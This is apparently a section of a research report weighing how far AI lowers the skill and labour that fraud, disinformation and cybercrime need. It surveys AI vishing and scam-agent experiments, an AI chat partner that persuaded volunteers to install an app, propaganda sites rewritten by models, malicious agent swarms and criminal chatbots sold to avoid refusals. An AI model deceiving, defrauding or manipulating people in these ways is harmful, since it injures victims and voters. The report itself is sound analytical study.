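The first method depends on speed. According to *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), a delay of more than about one second may make a victim suspicious. King reports that researchers had a system with a delay of 24 thousandths of a second by 2021. *Low-latency Real-time Voice Conversion on CPU* (2023) brought similar speed to free software on an ordinary home computer, but each trained model could imitate only one voice. *StreamVC* (Yang, Kartynnik and colleagues, 2024) presented a Google system that could imitate any target's voice during a call, even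 when running on a phone. Live conversation in a chosen person's voice had therefore become practical by about the beginning of 2024.

Voice-changing software changes only the sound of the voice. The caller's words, accent and intonation come through, so a caller from another country may still have the wrong accent. A person also has to stay on every call, think of answers and calm a frightened or doubtful victim. The software lets a good impostor pretend to be more people, but it does little to help someone who is bad at lying on the phone.

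### When AI does the talking

An AI that holds the conversation itself could also replace the caller. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built such a system, ViKing, from commercial services for phone calls, speech recognition, text generation and speech synthesis (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). Its operator supplied only a phone number, some facts about the victim, a goal and a character for the AI to play.

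The researchers recruited 240 people to act as employees of an invented company who held sensitive information. ViKing phoned them and got the information from 52%. It succeeded with 77% of those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

Those percentages may be higher than they would be in real life, because participants were role-playing and had nothing of their own to lose. The difference between the groups is more informative. A warning more than halved the AI's success, so the skill a caller needs depends partly on how well prepared the victim is.

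*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an AI agent could carry out a scam once the victim had been persuaded. The researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a web browser and had it attempt five scams, five times each, on real websites. One of them played a gullible victim who gave up passwords and security codes when asked. The agent completed 9 of the 25 attempts, or 36%. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a username or password.

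The hardest scam was a bank transfer. It took 26 browser actions and about three minutes, and it worked once in five attempts. In the successful attempt, the agent corrected several mistakes without help, such as failing to find the recipient. Since the victim always cooperated, the experiment can't show whether the agent could have persuaded anyone. The researchers also had to write about a thousand lines of code, mostly to handle live speech. Writing that code was a real obstacle for an unskilled person in 2024, but it is probably a much smaller one now that agents can write software.

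Voice agents still often fail at phone tasks in 2026. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven agents on legitimate phone tasks, and they completed 63.1% of calls on average and 52.2% of the complex ones. That failure rate might not matter to a fraudster who can cheaply call thousands of people, but it probably would to one who has spent weeks preparing a single call to a finance department.

### The labour inside a romance scam

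Some frauds need months of conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends a stranger by text, often poses as a possible partner, and eventually persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had been inside these scam operations. Most were low-level workers, whom traffickers had often forced to take part.

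The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them did the early work of contacting strangers and winning their trust. They copied much of it from scripts, and training and playbooks let people with no experience start quickly. The other 13% took over once a victim was ready to invest, or handled management, money laundering and technical work. The fake investment site was easy to get, and one worker had heard from a team leader that a copy with its source code cost a little over $200.

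The 87% figure is a share of one division's staff, and some of their work, such as a short video call to prove that a persona is real, isn't text, so the figure doesn't show that AI could do 87% of the crime. If AI did replace all of them, the other 39 people could handle at most about eight times as many victims, according to the labour model described earlier. Some of those 39 might have less to do, since they currently manage the people AI would replace.

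From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages, and pasted in a victim's chat history to get a suggested reply. Language became much less of a barrier, because a worker could write to victims in Arabic or Italian without knowing either. But none of the insiders reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to the models.

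The bosses also kept the final stage for their most experienced people. This stage is short but requires quick reactions to a victim's doubts, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. That is a reason to expect people to keep doing it even after AI becomes good at it, because saving a few hours of a specialist's time is worth little when a victim might hand over $100,000.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the trust-building by having 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, without telling them about the AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

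The exact gap is uncertain because there were so few volunteers. The two partners also recommended different kinds of app, and a productivity app may have been more appealing than a puzzle. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice. Still, the result suggests that AI can do this work at least as well as a new recruit.

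It took some engineering, though, because an ordinary chatbot replies instantly in long, perfect paragraphs and never starts a conversation. The researchers built software that added delays and typing errors, kept summaries of earlier days, and timed friendly messages to follow a silence. Someone who just asked a chatbot to be charming would have had worse results, at least with the models of the time.

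### Why a scammer might want to look implausible

The time it takes to talk to victims also affects whom scammers target. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that email scammers tell an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria to avoid replies from people who are unlikely to pay. Sending a million emails takes little effort, but each reply takes up the scammer's time, and most people who answered a more believable story would become suspicious before paying. The absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the few who still reply are the most likely to send money.

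Talking to someone is profitable for a scammer only if the chance that they pay, multiplied by the amount, is greater than the cost of the conversation. If a victim pays $2,000 and a conversation takes $20 worth of the scammer's time, at least one in 100 people who reply must pay for the scammer to break even. The scammer therefore needs a message that puts off nearly everyone who wouldn't pay. If AI cuts the cost to 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough, and the scammer can afford to send a believable message that also draws many replies from people who won't pay.

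This would expose people whom the old filter protected. A cautious person who would have deleted the Nigerian email may answer a plausible one, and even a small chance of fooling them now justifies the effort. People who waste scammers' time for fun would also do less good, because they would no longer be keeping a person busy.

Scammers would still need to filter their targets if a human specialist had to close the deal. If the specialist's time costs $200 for each person who reaches this stage, at least one in ten of them must pay for the scam to break even. The AI would have to filter people during the conversation by finding out who has money and who is easily persuaded. Human workers at scam companies already do this. Gressel and colleagues describe workers who had to learn a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few chats, before the team decided whether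 to continue.

That is good evidence that scammers care about wasted time, but it doesn't prove Herley's explanation of the absurd emails. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may simply be what poor beginners copy because it is cheap and once worked, while better-equipped scammers earn more with other stories. On that view, AI would improve scam messages by making up for beginners' lack of skill. Both explanations predict more believable messages, so the spread of such messages doesn't show whether scammers now worry less about wasted time or beginners have become better writers.

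### What people still had to prepare

The best-known deepfake fraud cost the British engineering company Arup about $25 million in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong was at first suspicious of a request for a secret transaction, but made 15 transfers after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the fake video in advance from public recordings.

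AI made the familiar faces and voices. The fraudsters still had to find an employee who could send such large sums, know whose orders he would follow, invent a reason for secrecy and have accounts ready to receive the money. If the police were right about the video, they also had to plan a meeting in which the fake colleagues wouldn't need to answer many questions. These tasks required knowledge of how companies work, which a voice-cloning service doesn't provide.

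The division of labour is unusually well documented in a second case from the same month, which involved no theft. Tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. He paid Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs, and a telecommunications company transmitted the calls.

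Making the clone was the cheap part of the operation and needed no technical specialist. Kramer supplied knowledge of elections and a way to reach voters. The message was a recording meant to keep people from voting, so nobody had to hold a conversation or collect money. A thief would usually have to do at least one of these, and often both, so this case is a poor guide to how easily a beginner could have stolen money.

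Both cases are old by the standards of this technology. A fraudster in 2026 could use an agent to research a company's staff or suggest a pretext, so preparation probably takes fewer hours. But the fraudster still needs people to open accounts for the stolen money and empty them before the bank reacts.

### What the fraud complaints count

The FBI first reported AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, involving losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That is about 2% of the more than one million complaints and about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related sum, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

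The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The type of crime may explain the difference, rather than AI making scammers better at extracting money. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts losses from AI-related investment scams at $632 million, which is 71% of the AI total. Investment scams made up only about 41% of losses overall, and they tend to involve large sums with or without AI.

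The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. The listening experiments suggest that some victims won't suspect a cloned voice, so they won't mention AI in a complaint. Victims of romance scams also can't know whether ChatGPT polished the messages. But people now mistake many real voices for fakes, so some victims may blame AI for a call that an ordinary impostor made.

We would learn very little about operator skill even from a perfect count of AI-related fraud, because victims don't see the person running the scam. They can't report how many hours it took, which steps AI performed or whether the scammer had years of experience. With only one year of figures, we also can't tell how fast AI-related complaints are rising. As with the intrusions of autumn 2026, any increase could come from new offenders or from existing ones becoming more active.

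## How many people does a disinformation campaign still need?

Unlike a fraudster, who has to persuade one victim to pay and then get hold of the money, a propagandist usually needs thousands of people to see a message and take it seriously. Before generative AI, this could take a large staff. The best-documented example is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 presidential election.

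### The Internet Research Agency

The IRA employed hundreds of people, more than 80 of whom were working on its American project by July 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018) mentions records of about 500 staff and a budget of about $1 million a month. In *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova*, FBI agent Holt (2018) put actual spending in 2016 at about $12 million.

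That $12 million paid for all of Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and the European Union. If the American project's share of the cost matched its share of the IRA's staff, it cost about $2 million a year. This is a rough guess, because Project Lakhta included other companies too. Very little of the money went on advertising. Facebook and Instagram advertisements accounted for about $66,000 of a proposed budget of more than $10 million for the first half of 2018.

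The staff had to write posts, make them sound American, run the accounts, build an audience and judge what was working. The indictment describes "specialists" who worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of American holidays to post about. They ran hundreds of accounts and themed pages such as "Secured Borders". The agency tracked the size of groups and how many comments their posts drew. It also recruited and paid real Americans to take part in rallies.

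Some of this work would be trivial today. Two employees toured the United States for three weeks in 2014 to gather intelligence, but in 2016 the team was still learning the basics from a Texas activist, who advised them to focus on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida". A chatbot could now tell them that in seconds, though it would be less help with getting a stranger in Texas to trust them.

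Estimates of the IRA's output are hard to reconcile. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that a team of 400 produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the campaign. That is only two or three per person per week, so either the count leaves out much of what they produced or writing took up little of their time. Which explanation is right matters because writing is the work AI can most easily take over.

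### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares two ways of producing short social media posts. Either people write everything, or a language model writes drafts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one.

Suppose a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts in that time, so each post costs *w*/*L*. If reviewing a draft is *a* times as fast as writing a post, generating a draft costs *c*, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable, then an AI-assisted post costs:

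(*w*/(*aL*) + *c*) / *p*

Dividing by *p* accounts for the work of reviewing unusable drafts. When drafts cost little to generate, AI saves money if *a* is greater than 1/*p*. For example, if only one draft in four is usable, reviewing has to be more than four times as fast as writing.

Musser took wages and posting quotas from press reports about Russian propaganda jobs, which paid roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and required 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost was 44 cents a post. Nobody had measured how fast propagandists could review AI drafts, so Musser assumed reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing, a range loosely based on studies of programmers. On average, AI would save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it would cut the cost by about two-thirds, saving over $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts.

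Generating text has become much cheaper since then, but this changes the result surprisingly little. The table below assumes a worker who earns $6.60 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, which gives Musser's average of 44 cents a post. It also assumes that reviewing is five times as fast as writing, unless it gives another speed. For the cost of a draft, it uses Musser's rough average of one cent at 2023 prices and assumes a hundredth of that at 2026 prices.

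| Method | Cost per post | Full-time staff for ten million posts a year |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 44 cents | 333 |
| People review every draft, 75% usable, 2023 prices | 13.1 cents | 89 |
| The same at 2026 prices | 11.7 cents | 89 |
| 2026 prices, 95% usable | 9.3 cents | 70 |
| 2026 prices, 95% usable, review ten times as fast as writing | 4.6 cents | 35 |
| 2026 prices, people check only one post in 20 | 0.45 cents | 3 |

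Even if generating text were free, a campaign would save only 1.3 cents a post compared with the second row. Reviewing was the main cost in 2023, at 8.8 of the 9.8 cents spent on each draft, and at 2026 prices it is nearly the whole cost. Better drafts reduce the staff needed somewhat, but it shrinks to a handful only when people stop checking most of what they publish.

Using agents could offset some of the saving from lower prices. An agent that reads a long conversation and plans its reply may process a hundred times as much text as it posts, which would bring the cost of a reply back to about a cent. That is still far less than paying someone to review it.

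Musser emphasises that the model covers only writing. For some operations, maintaining fake accounts or finding ways to distribute the posts may cost more than writing them. If 50 of the IRA's 80 American specialists did nothing but write, then with the savings in the second row, 13 people could do their work. The project would still need 43 people, or 30 if it needed no writers at all.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

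DCWeekly.org, which claimed to be an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation, switched to AI while researchers could still retrieve everything it had published. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

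After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues used that period as the baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against the slump would have made the increase look bigger. They couldn't rule out that other changes inside the operation, such as new staff or more money, contributed to the increase.

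We also can't convert the increase into jobs saved, because nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran the site. The operators had previously copied and pasted, which takes little labour and hardly any skill. AI mainly added the ability to produce articles in fresh wording, with a political slant of their choice, that a search for copied sentences wouldn't find. It also translated Russian sources and scored stories for importance, which probably helped them choose what to publish.

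The researchers report that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch, because the average entropy of its articles rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Entropy is low when an article sticks to one topic and high when it mixes several. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated entropy for each article separately. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score close to zero. The change in sources is better evidence, since the site could use mainstream articles once AI could add the desired slant.

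To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site's switch to AI and ten published after it. The analysis included 880 people. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Since the older articles were mostly copied from other outlets, AI had roughly matched the writing of established partisan media.

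Nobody seems to have checked the new articles very carefully. Some contained notes from the model about its instructions, including one that it had adopted a "cynical tone" towards NATO and the US government. Another included a statement that a language model had written it. These mistakes helped researchers understand how the operation worked. The operators apparently accepted the risk in the last row of the table, and many readers still found the site believable.

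Most of the AI-written articles, however, were probably there to make the site look like a busy newspaper, so that its few carefully invented stories would seem credible. One of those stories, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of people on social media, and members of Congress repeated it. AI made it much easier to fill the site, but a person still had to choose which false story to tell.

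### The operations of October 2026

Three years later, models were far better, but two operations that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 still relied heavily on older methods. In Latin America, Russian operatives ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that they recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research without AI.

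The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They used it less often to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, though some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to provoke official denials.

One report described how they impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one of these events. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The idea worked because somebody understood how the event would look in Poland. AI might have suggested the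 idea, but the published accounts contain no evidence that it did.

The Iranian operation relied more on AI for its content. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

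One fluent journalist could have written about seven articles a month without AI, so AI probably reduced the operation's need for skill more than its need for labour. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DCWeekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years earlier to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. But not every placement needed an editor's approval. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and publish without an editor reviewing the post first.

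OpenAI could see only what these people did with its own product. The Russians may have automated other work with open-weight models, and their reports are hard to trust because they claimed credit for events they hadn't caused. Such exaggeration could also distort their own decisions, because superiors can't tell which methods work if staff inflate their successes to please them, even if AI summarises the results quickly.

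Other disclosures from 2026 describe operations that required a lot of organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes another cluster of Russian accounts, which promoted an "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a Chinese law enforcement effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". A state with plenty of staff has little reason to dismiss people just because AI could do some of their work. The size of these operations therefore reflects how many people states chose to use, which may be far more than a small group would need.

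### Swarms of AI agents

Researchers are particularly worried about campaigns that could run with hardly any staff. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. With such a swarm, one operator could run thousands of invented people, each with a different style, whereas older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages.

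Running accounts is a large part of the labour, so handing it to AI agents could greatly reduce the number of people needed. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each account takes half an hour of human attention a day, 1,000 accounts need 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. If agents run the accounts and a person has to step in for half an hour at only 1% of them each day, the total is five hours. Problems may not be spread so evenly, though. A platform that recognises one account by its behaviour might ban hundreds of similar ones the same afternoon.

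*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes swarms from AI-assisted writing and from networks of invented people under central control. DCWeekly was a case of AI-assisted writing. The seven Iranian journalists were invented people, but human operators seem to have managed them. Agents that change their own goals are a more distant possibility, which the paper treats as speculative.

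Some components already exist. The same paper cites experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of a chosen character. Nobody has tested these models in a coordinated real-world campaign. Operators are also automating account management. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts used to ask ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. Such code can save labour even when no AI agent decides what to say or whom to approach.

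The more alarming abilities are projections. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that swarms may run millions of small experiments to find the most effective wording, infiltrate communities and create the appearance of consensus. They cite real advances in planning and memory, but the combination hasn't appeared in a documented campaign. An undetected swarm would leave no public record, so the lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring.

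The 2026 paper predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first. People would contribute local knowledge, credibility, access to platforms and strategic judgement, while AI would provide translation, variation and volume. OpenAI's findings in October were similar, and this is the most realistic description of a campaign in 2026. Such a team could be much smaller than the IRA, but it would still need someone who knows the country it targets.

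### Is reach the real limit?

A more basic objection is that propagandists never lacked material. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. If the hard part is getting people to notice and believe a message, a thousand more messages may achieve almost nothing.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises several reasons for this view. Most people see very little misinformation, and most misinformation works without being more realistic. AI hardly changes the systems that decide which users see a targeted message, and many recipients ignore personalised messages, which limits their effect. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later paper on the 2024 elections, makes a similar case and adds that people's social and personal circumstances influence their votes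 more than AI-generated content does.

The Internet Research Agency's material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but "reached" can mean as little as one post in a crowded feed. On Twitter, according to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If hundreds of employees couldn't produce a measurable effect, writing faster might not have changed much.

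AI-generated campaigns have also struggled with distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Stop News," an operation whose channels featured an AI newsreader. Its 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone reshared them or that the media cited them. In 2024, Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations for the company, said that AI helped with volume and translation but didn't solve the main problem, distribution (KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*).

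Newer evidence on persuasion only partly answers the objection. The DCWeekly survey shows that AI-written propaganda can change what people say they believe just after reading it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. But participants in a survey or experiment have agreed to read or talk, while people on social media can scroll past.

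A conversation might hold people's attention for longer. In a week-long chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues, AI gained more trust than human partners did. If automated accounts can befriend strangers as effectively, they could build an audience as well as write for one. But the participants had volunteered to chat, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would answer an unknown account.

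Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about quality is weaker, because the reader a campaign must convince is sometimes an editor. One outlet that published the invented Iranian journalists' work already had nearly two million Facebook followers. The same operation's social media comments, which had no ready audience, went almost unnoticed. OpenAI likewise found that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

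Even where few people use the internet, a false story posted online could reach people offline through intermediaries. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that the people who are online include many journalists, politicians and teachers, whose posts feed radio programmes and local conversation. The propagandist would still have to know whom people listen to and what they would find plausible.

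AI may also make repetition more effective. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times. Campaigns exploit this by posting identical text from many accounts, but the copying makes the accounts easier to detect. A model can immediately reword a message a thousand times, which would be tedious for a person. The accounts may then stay active longer, although they still have to reach people.

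Some campaigns hardly need a human audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite analysis of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit. Its main readers appear to be programs that collect text for training AI models. For this purpose, the amount of text matters much more than the number of human readers, and AI makes text easy to produce in bulk. Volume also matters more than audience size in harassment, where the only reader who matters is the victim. Someone who once needed a dozen helpers to abuse a journalist around the clock may soon need only an AI agent and enough accounts that the platform hasn't banned.

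## Do criminal markets show that skilled people are needed less?

Criminal markets can provide evidence about many operators at once, while a single fraud or intrusion shows only what one operator managed to do. People who pay for skill have a good reason to stop once AI can replace it.

Suppose a gang pays a programmer $1,000 for a piece of malware, and an unskilled member finds that AI can produce an equally good one for $50 and a day's work. The gang will stop hiring the programmer, who will have to charge less or find other work. If this happens widely, pay for criminal programmers should fall, job offers should become rarer, and more newcomers should succeed.

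But the price of a program can easily fall even when gangs need skilled people as much as ever. If AI makes the programmer five times as fast but is useless to a novice, the programmer can charge $300 for each program and still earn more than before. Pay per hour is therefore better evidence than price per program.

Pay can also fall because more skilled people want the work. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users were increasingly worried about losing legitimate programming jobs to AI, and they think layoffs could push skilled developers into cybercrime. That would lower pay for criminal programmers even if AI had replaced none of them.

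### What forum users say about AI

The fullest evidence on whether newcomers succeed comes from a March 2026 study by Hughes and colleagues. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "LLM", "GPT" and "vibe coding", and collected whole threads because a reply often makes little sense alone. They found 808,526 threads and kept the 97,895 dating from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 10 December 2025.

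Many of these had nothing to do with generative AI, because the search also included words like "model" and "prompt". The researchers chose about 3,200 threads for close reading: 300 at random, 300 spread across topics that software had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as about vibe coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model selected longer and more relevant threads, but its selection made vibe coding look much more common than it was and missed other uses of AI that appeared in the random samples. It also labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, but the label was almost always wrong, so the researchers didn't use it to count novices' successes.

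In the threads studied, unskilled people were keen on AI but rarely reported success with it. Talk of "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold for crime without the usual restrictions, was mostly speculation and requests for free access. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts, which probably work because others have already used them. When an AI-written program fails, somebody has to find out why, and one user warned that without basic knowledge "you won't know what part of the code broke".

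People who could already program said AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary software. One had tried ten email-sorting scripts before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time.

AI made more difference to schemes that already relied on automation. In search-engine fraud, people fill websites with text to attract visitors and collect advertising money, and AI lets them fill far more pages. It also helps people who run social media bots vary their posts, which hides the patterns platforms look for. But users complained that income from websites was falling, partly because Google's AI summaries gave people less reason to visit the sites. They had to publish more to earn the same amount, and they still did much of the editing by hand. Many of the new schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

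Hughes and colleagues compared these findings with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person runs the equivalent of a whole criminal gang, using AI agents to provide the services that criminals now rent from each other. Some people would still have to keep unreliable tools running, and rival operators would fight over infected machines and customers. In "Vibercrime", skilled people save a little time, newcomers arrive with fragile programs they don't understand, and the business otherwise stays the same.

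The first future should eliminate much of the demand for hired help, while the second should produce more sellers with worse products. The researchers found some signs of both but concluded that even talk of Vibercrime "may be overstating the level of disruption to date".

Part of their explanation is that newcomers learn from other people. When one forum user proudly described using AI to hide a malicious program from antivirus software, another replied that a security analyst would celebrate if this was the next generation of malware. The AI had given the first user a method, but an experienced person had to point out that the method was poor. Forums also offer company and a reputation, which are hard to get from a chatbot.

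However, people who learn alone from a chatbot have little reason to post on a forum, so the study could easily miss them. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI really helped, people would be selling tools and guides for it. This is persuasive for chatbots that need careful prompting, but less so for an agent that needs little more than a goal. A lack of discussion also doesn't always mean that AI failed to help. Hughes and colleagues suggest that talk about AI-written articles declined because the methods had started to work, although people had reported successes before that decline.

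The study also came too early to show much about agents. Coding agents existed by December 2025, but OpenAI's Codex came up least often of the six AI products whose mentions the researchers counted. They found almost no discussion of agents for running servers or cashing out, and ARTEX didn't appear until summer 2026. The study is good evidence that three years of chatbots and coding assistants did little to help beginners on these forums. It doesn't show whether that was still true by autumn 2026, and the researchers said a major innovation might break through that year.

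When the University of Edinburgh announced the findings on 4 May 2026, Collier told industry, "don't panic yet". He was more worried about companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. Easier targets can reduce the skill an attack requires, even if attackers get no better.

A second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), has slightly newer data and separates the steps of a fraud. It covers nine communities on Dread, a discussion site reached through the anonymity network Tor, from February 2018 to January 2026. Of 373,024 posts and comments, 1,102 mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The community for attacks on banks had three mentions of AI, and the one for money laundering had five.

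Those two communities are small, but at the average rate they would have had about 19 and 33 mentions. AI therefore seems to have interested people who build tools much more than people who take or launder money. The search covered product names and terms such as "deepfake" but not the word "AI" alone, so it must have missed some discussion. It also measured talk rather than use, and someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter to a bank may never mention it.

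### What a criminal chatbot costs

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 criminal chatbot services on sale in 2023, along with 198 projects on public platforms. The services cost between 78 cents for 50 messages and $199 a month. The paper also notes that a worm, a conventional malicious program, cost $399. Two months of the most expensive chatbot cost almost as much, but gave the buyer only drafts to test and repair rather than a finished product like the worm.

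The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses took in $28,325 from 84 payments in under two months, so the chatbot seems to have had few paying customers despite making headlines around the world.

The services that did arrive often produced programs that ran but achieved little, so a novice who judged them by whether they ran would have been misled. *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed* reports that in one test, none of 22 working programs damaged or extracted data from a call-centre system with known weaknesses. In another, seven of 39 launched successful attacks on a website designed to be vulnerable, though not the attacks the researchers had asked for.

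Later services have generally advertised lower prices:

| Service | On sale from | Advertised price | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | July 2023 | €109 a month | The researchers paid but got no access |
| BLACKHATGPT | August 2023 | $199 a month | The researchers paid but got no access |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month, or $220 for life | Little independent testing |
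| MessiahGPT | First half of 2026 | From $8 | No independent benchmark |

The WormGPT 4 prices come from Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, and the MessiahGPT prices from Paubox, an email security company. The security company Rapid7 reports that the newer products share no code with the original WormGPT and are often simple wrappers around commercial models. The apparent drop of more than half in the price of a criminal chatbot therefore compares different products. The newer products' prices depend on what the commercial models cost and what people will pay to avoid refusals, so they are weak evidence of the price of a skilled criminal's time.

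The market also looks small for a criminal industry. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* reports an estimate by the security company Group-IB that several vendors had more than 1,000 users between them, at prices from $30 a month. A thousand users at that price would bring in $30,000 a month.

Many more people may be curious about criminal AI tools. In February 2026, someone claimed to have leaked the details of over 19,000 users of a site that used the WormGPT name. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, found no link between the site and the original developer and thought such sites might be selling nothing. A long list of users could therefore mean that many criminals have a working tool or that many people were scammed.

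Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* nevertheless concludes that the barrier to entry "has collapsed". Almost anyone can afford these tools at such low prices, but that lowers the skill barrier only if the tools work for unskilled people, which hardly anyone has tested since Lin and colleagues. The specialised services may also matter less than they seem to. ReliaQuest, another security company, argues that building a good criminal AI tool is expensive, so criminals do better by abusing existing models. If ReliaQuest is right, most of the AI that is useful in cybercrime is never listed for sale on criminal markets.

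### Who still gets hired

Job advertisements are more direct evidence of whether gangs need fewer skilled people. AI voices could replace callers who speak convincing English, so gangs should be advertising for fewer of them if the technology is good enough. ReliaQuest reports that specialists on criminal forums now offer to build AI call centres, which would compete with these callers. These offers don't prove that anyone has bought an AI call centre, or that one does the job as well as people.

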